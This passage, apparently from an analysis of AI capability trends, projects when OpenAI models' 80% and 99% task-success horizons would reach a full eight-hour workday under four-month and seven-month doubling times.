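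If performance on real work and on benchmarks improves at the same pace, a 33-fold gap means real work lags by about five doublings. At one doubling every four months, OpenAI's 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes in October 2026 to a full eight-hour day by about mid-2028. At one every seven months, it would get there in the second half of 2029. At the faster pace, going from 80% to 99% success on day-long tasks would then take about another year and a half if the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, or almost three and a half years if k stayed near 0.43, as in OpenAI's October figures.
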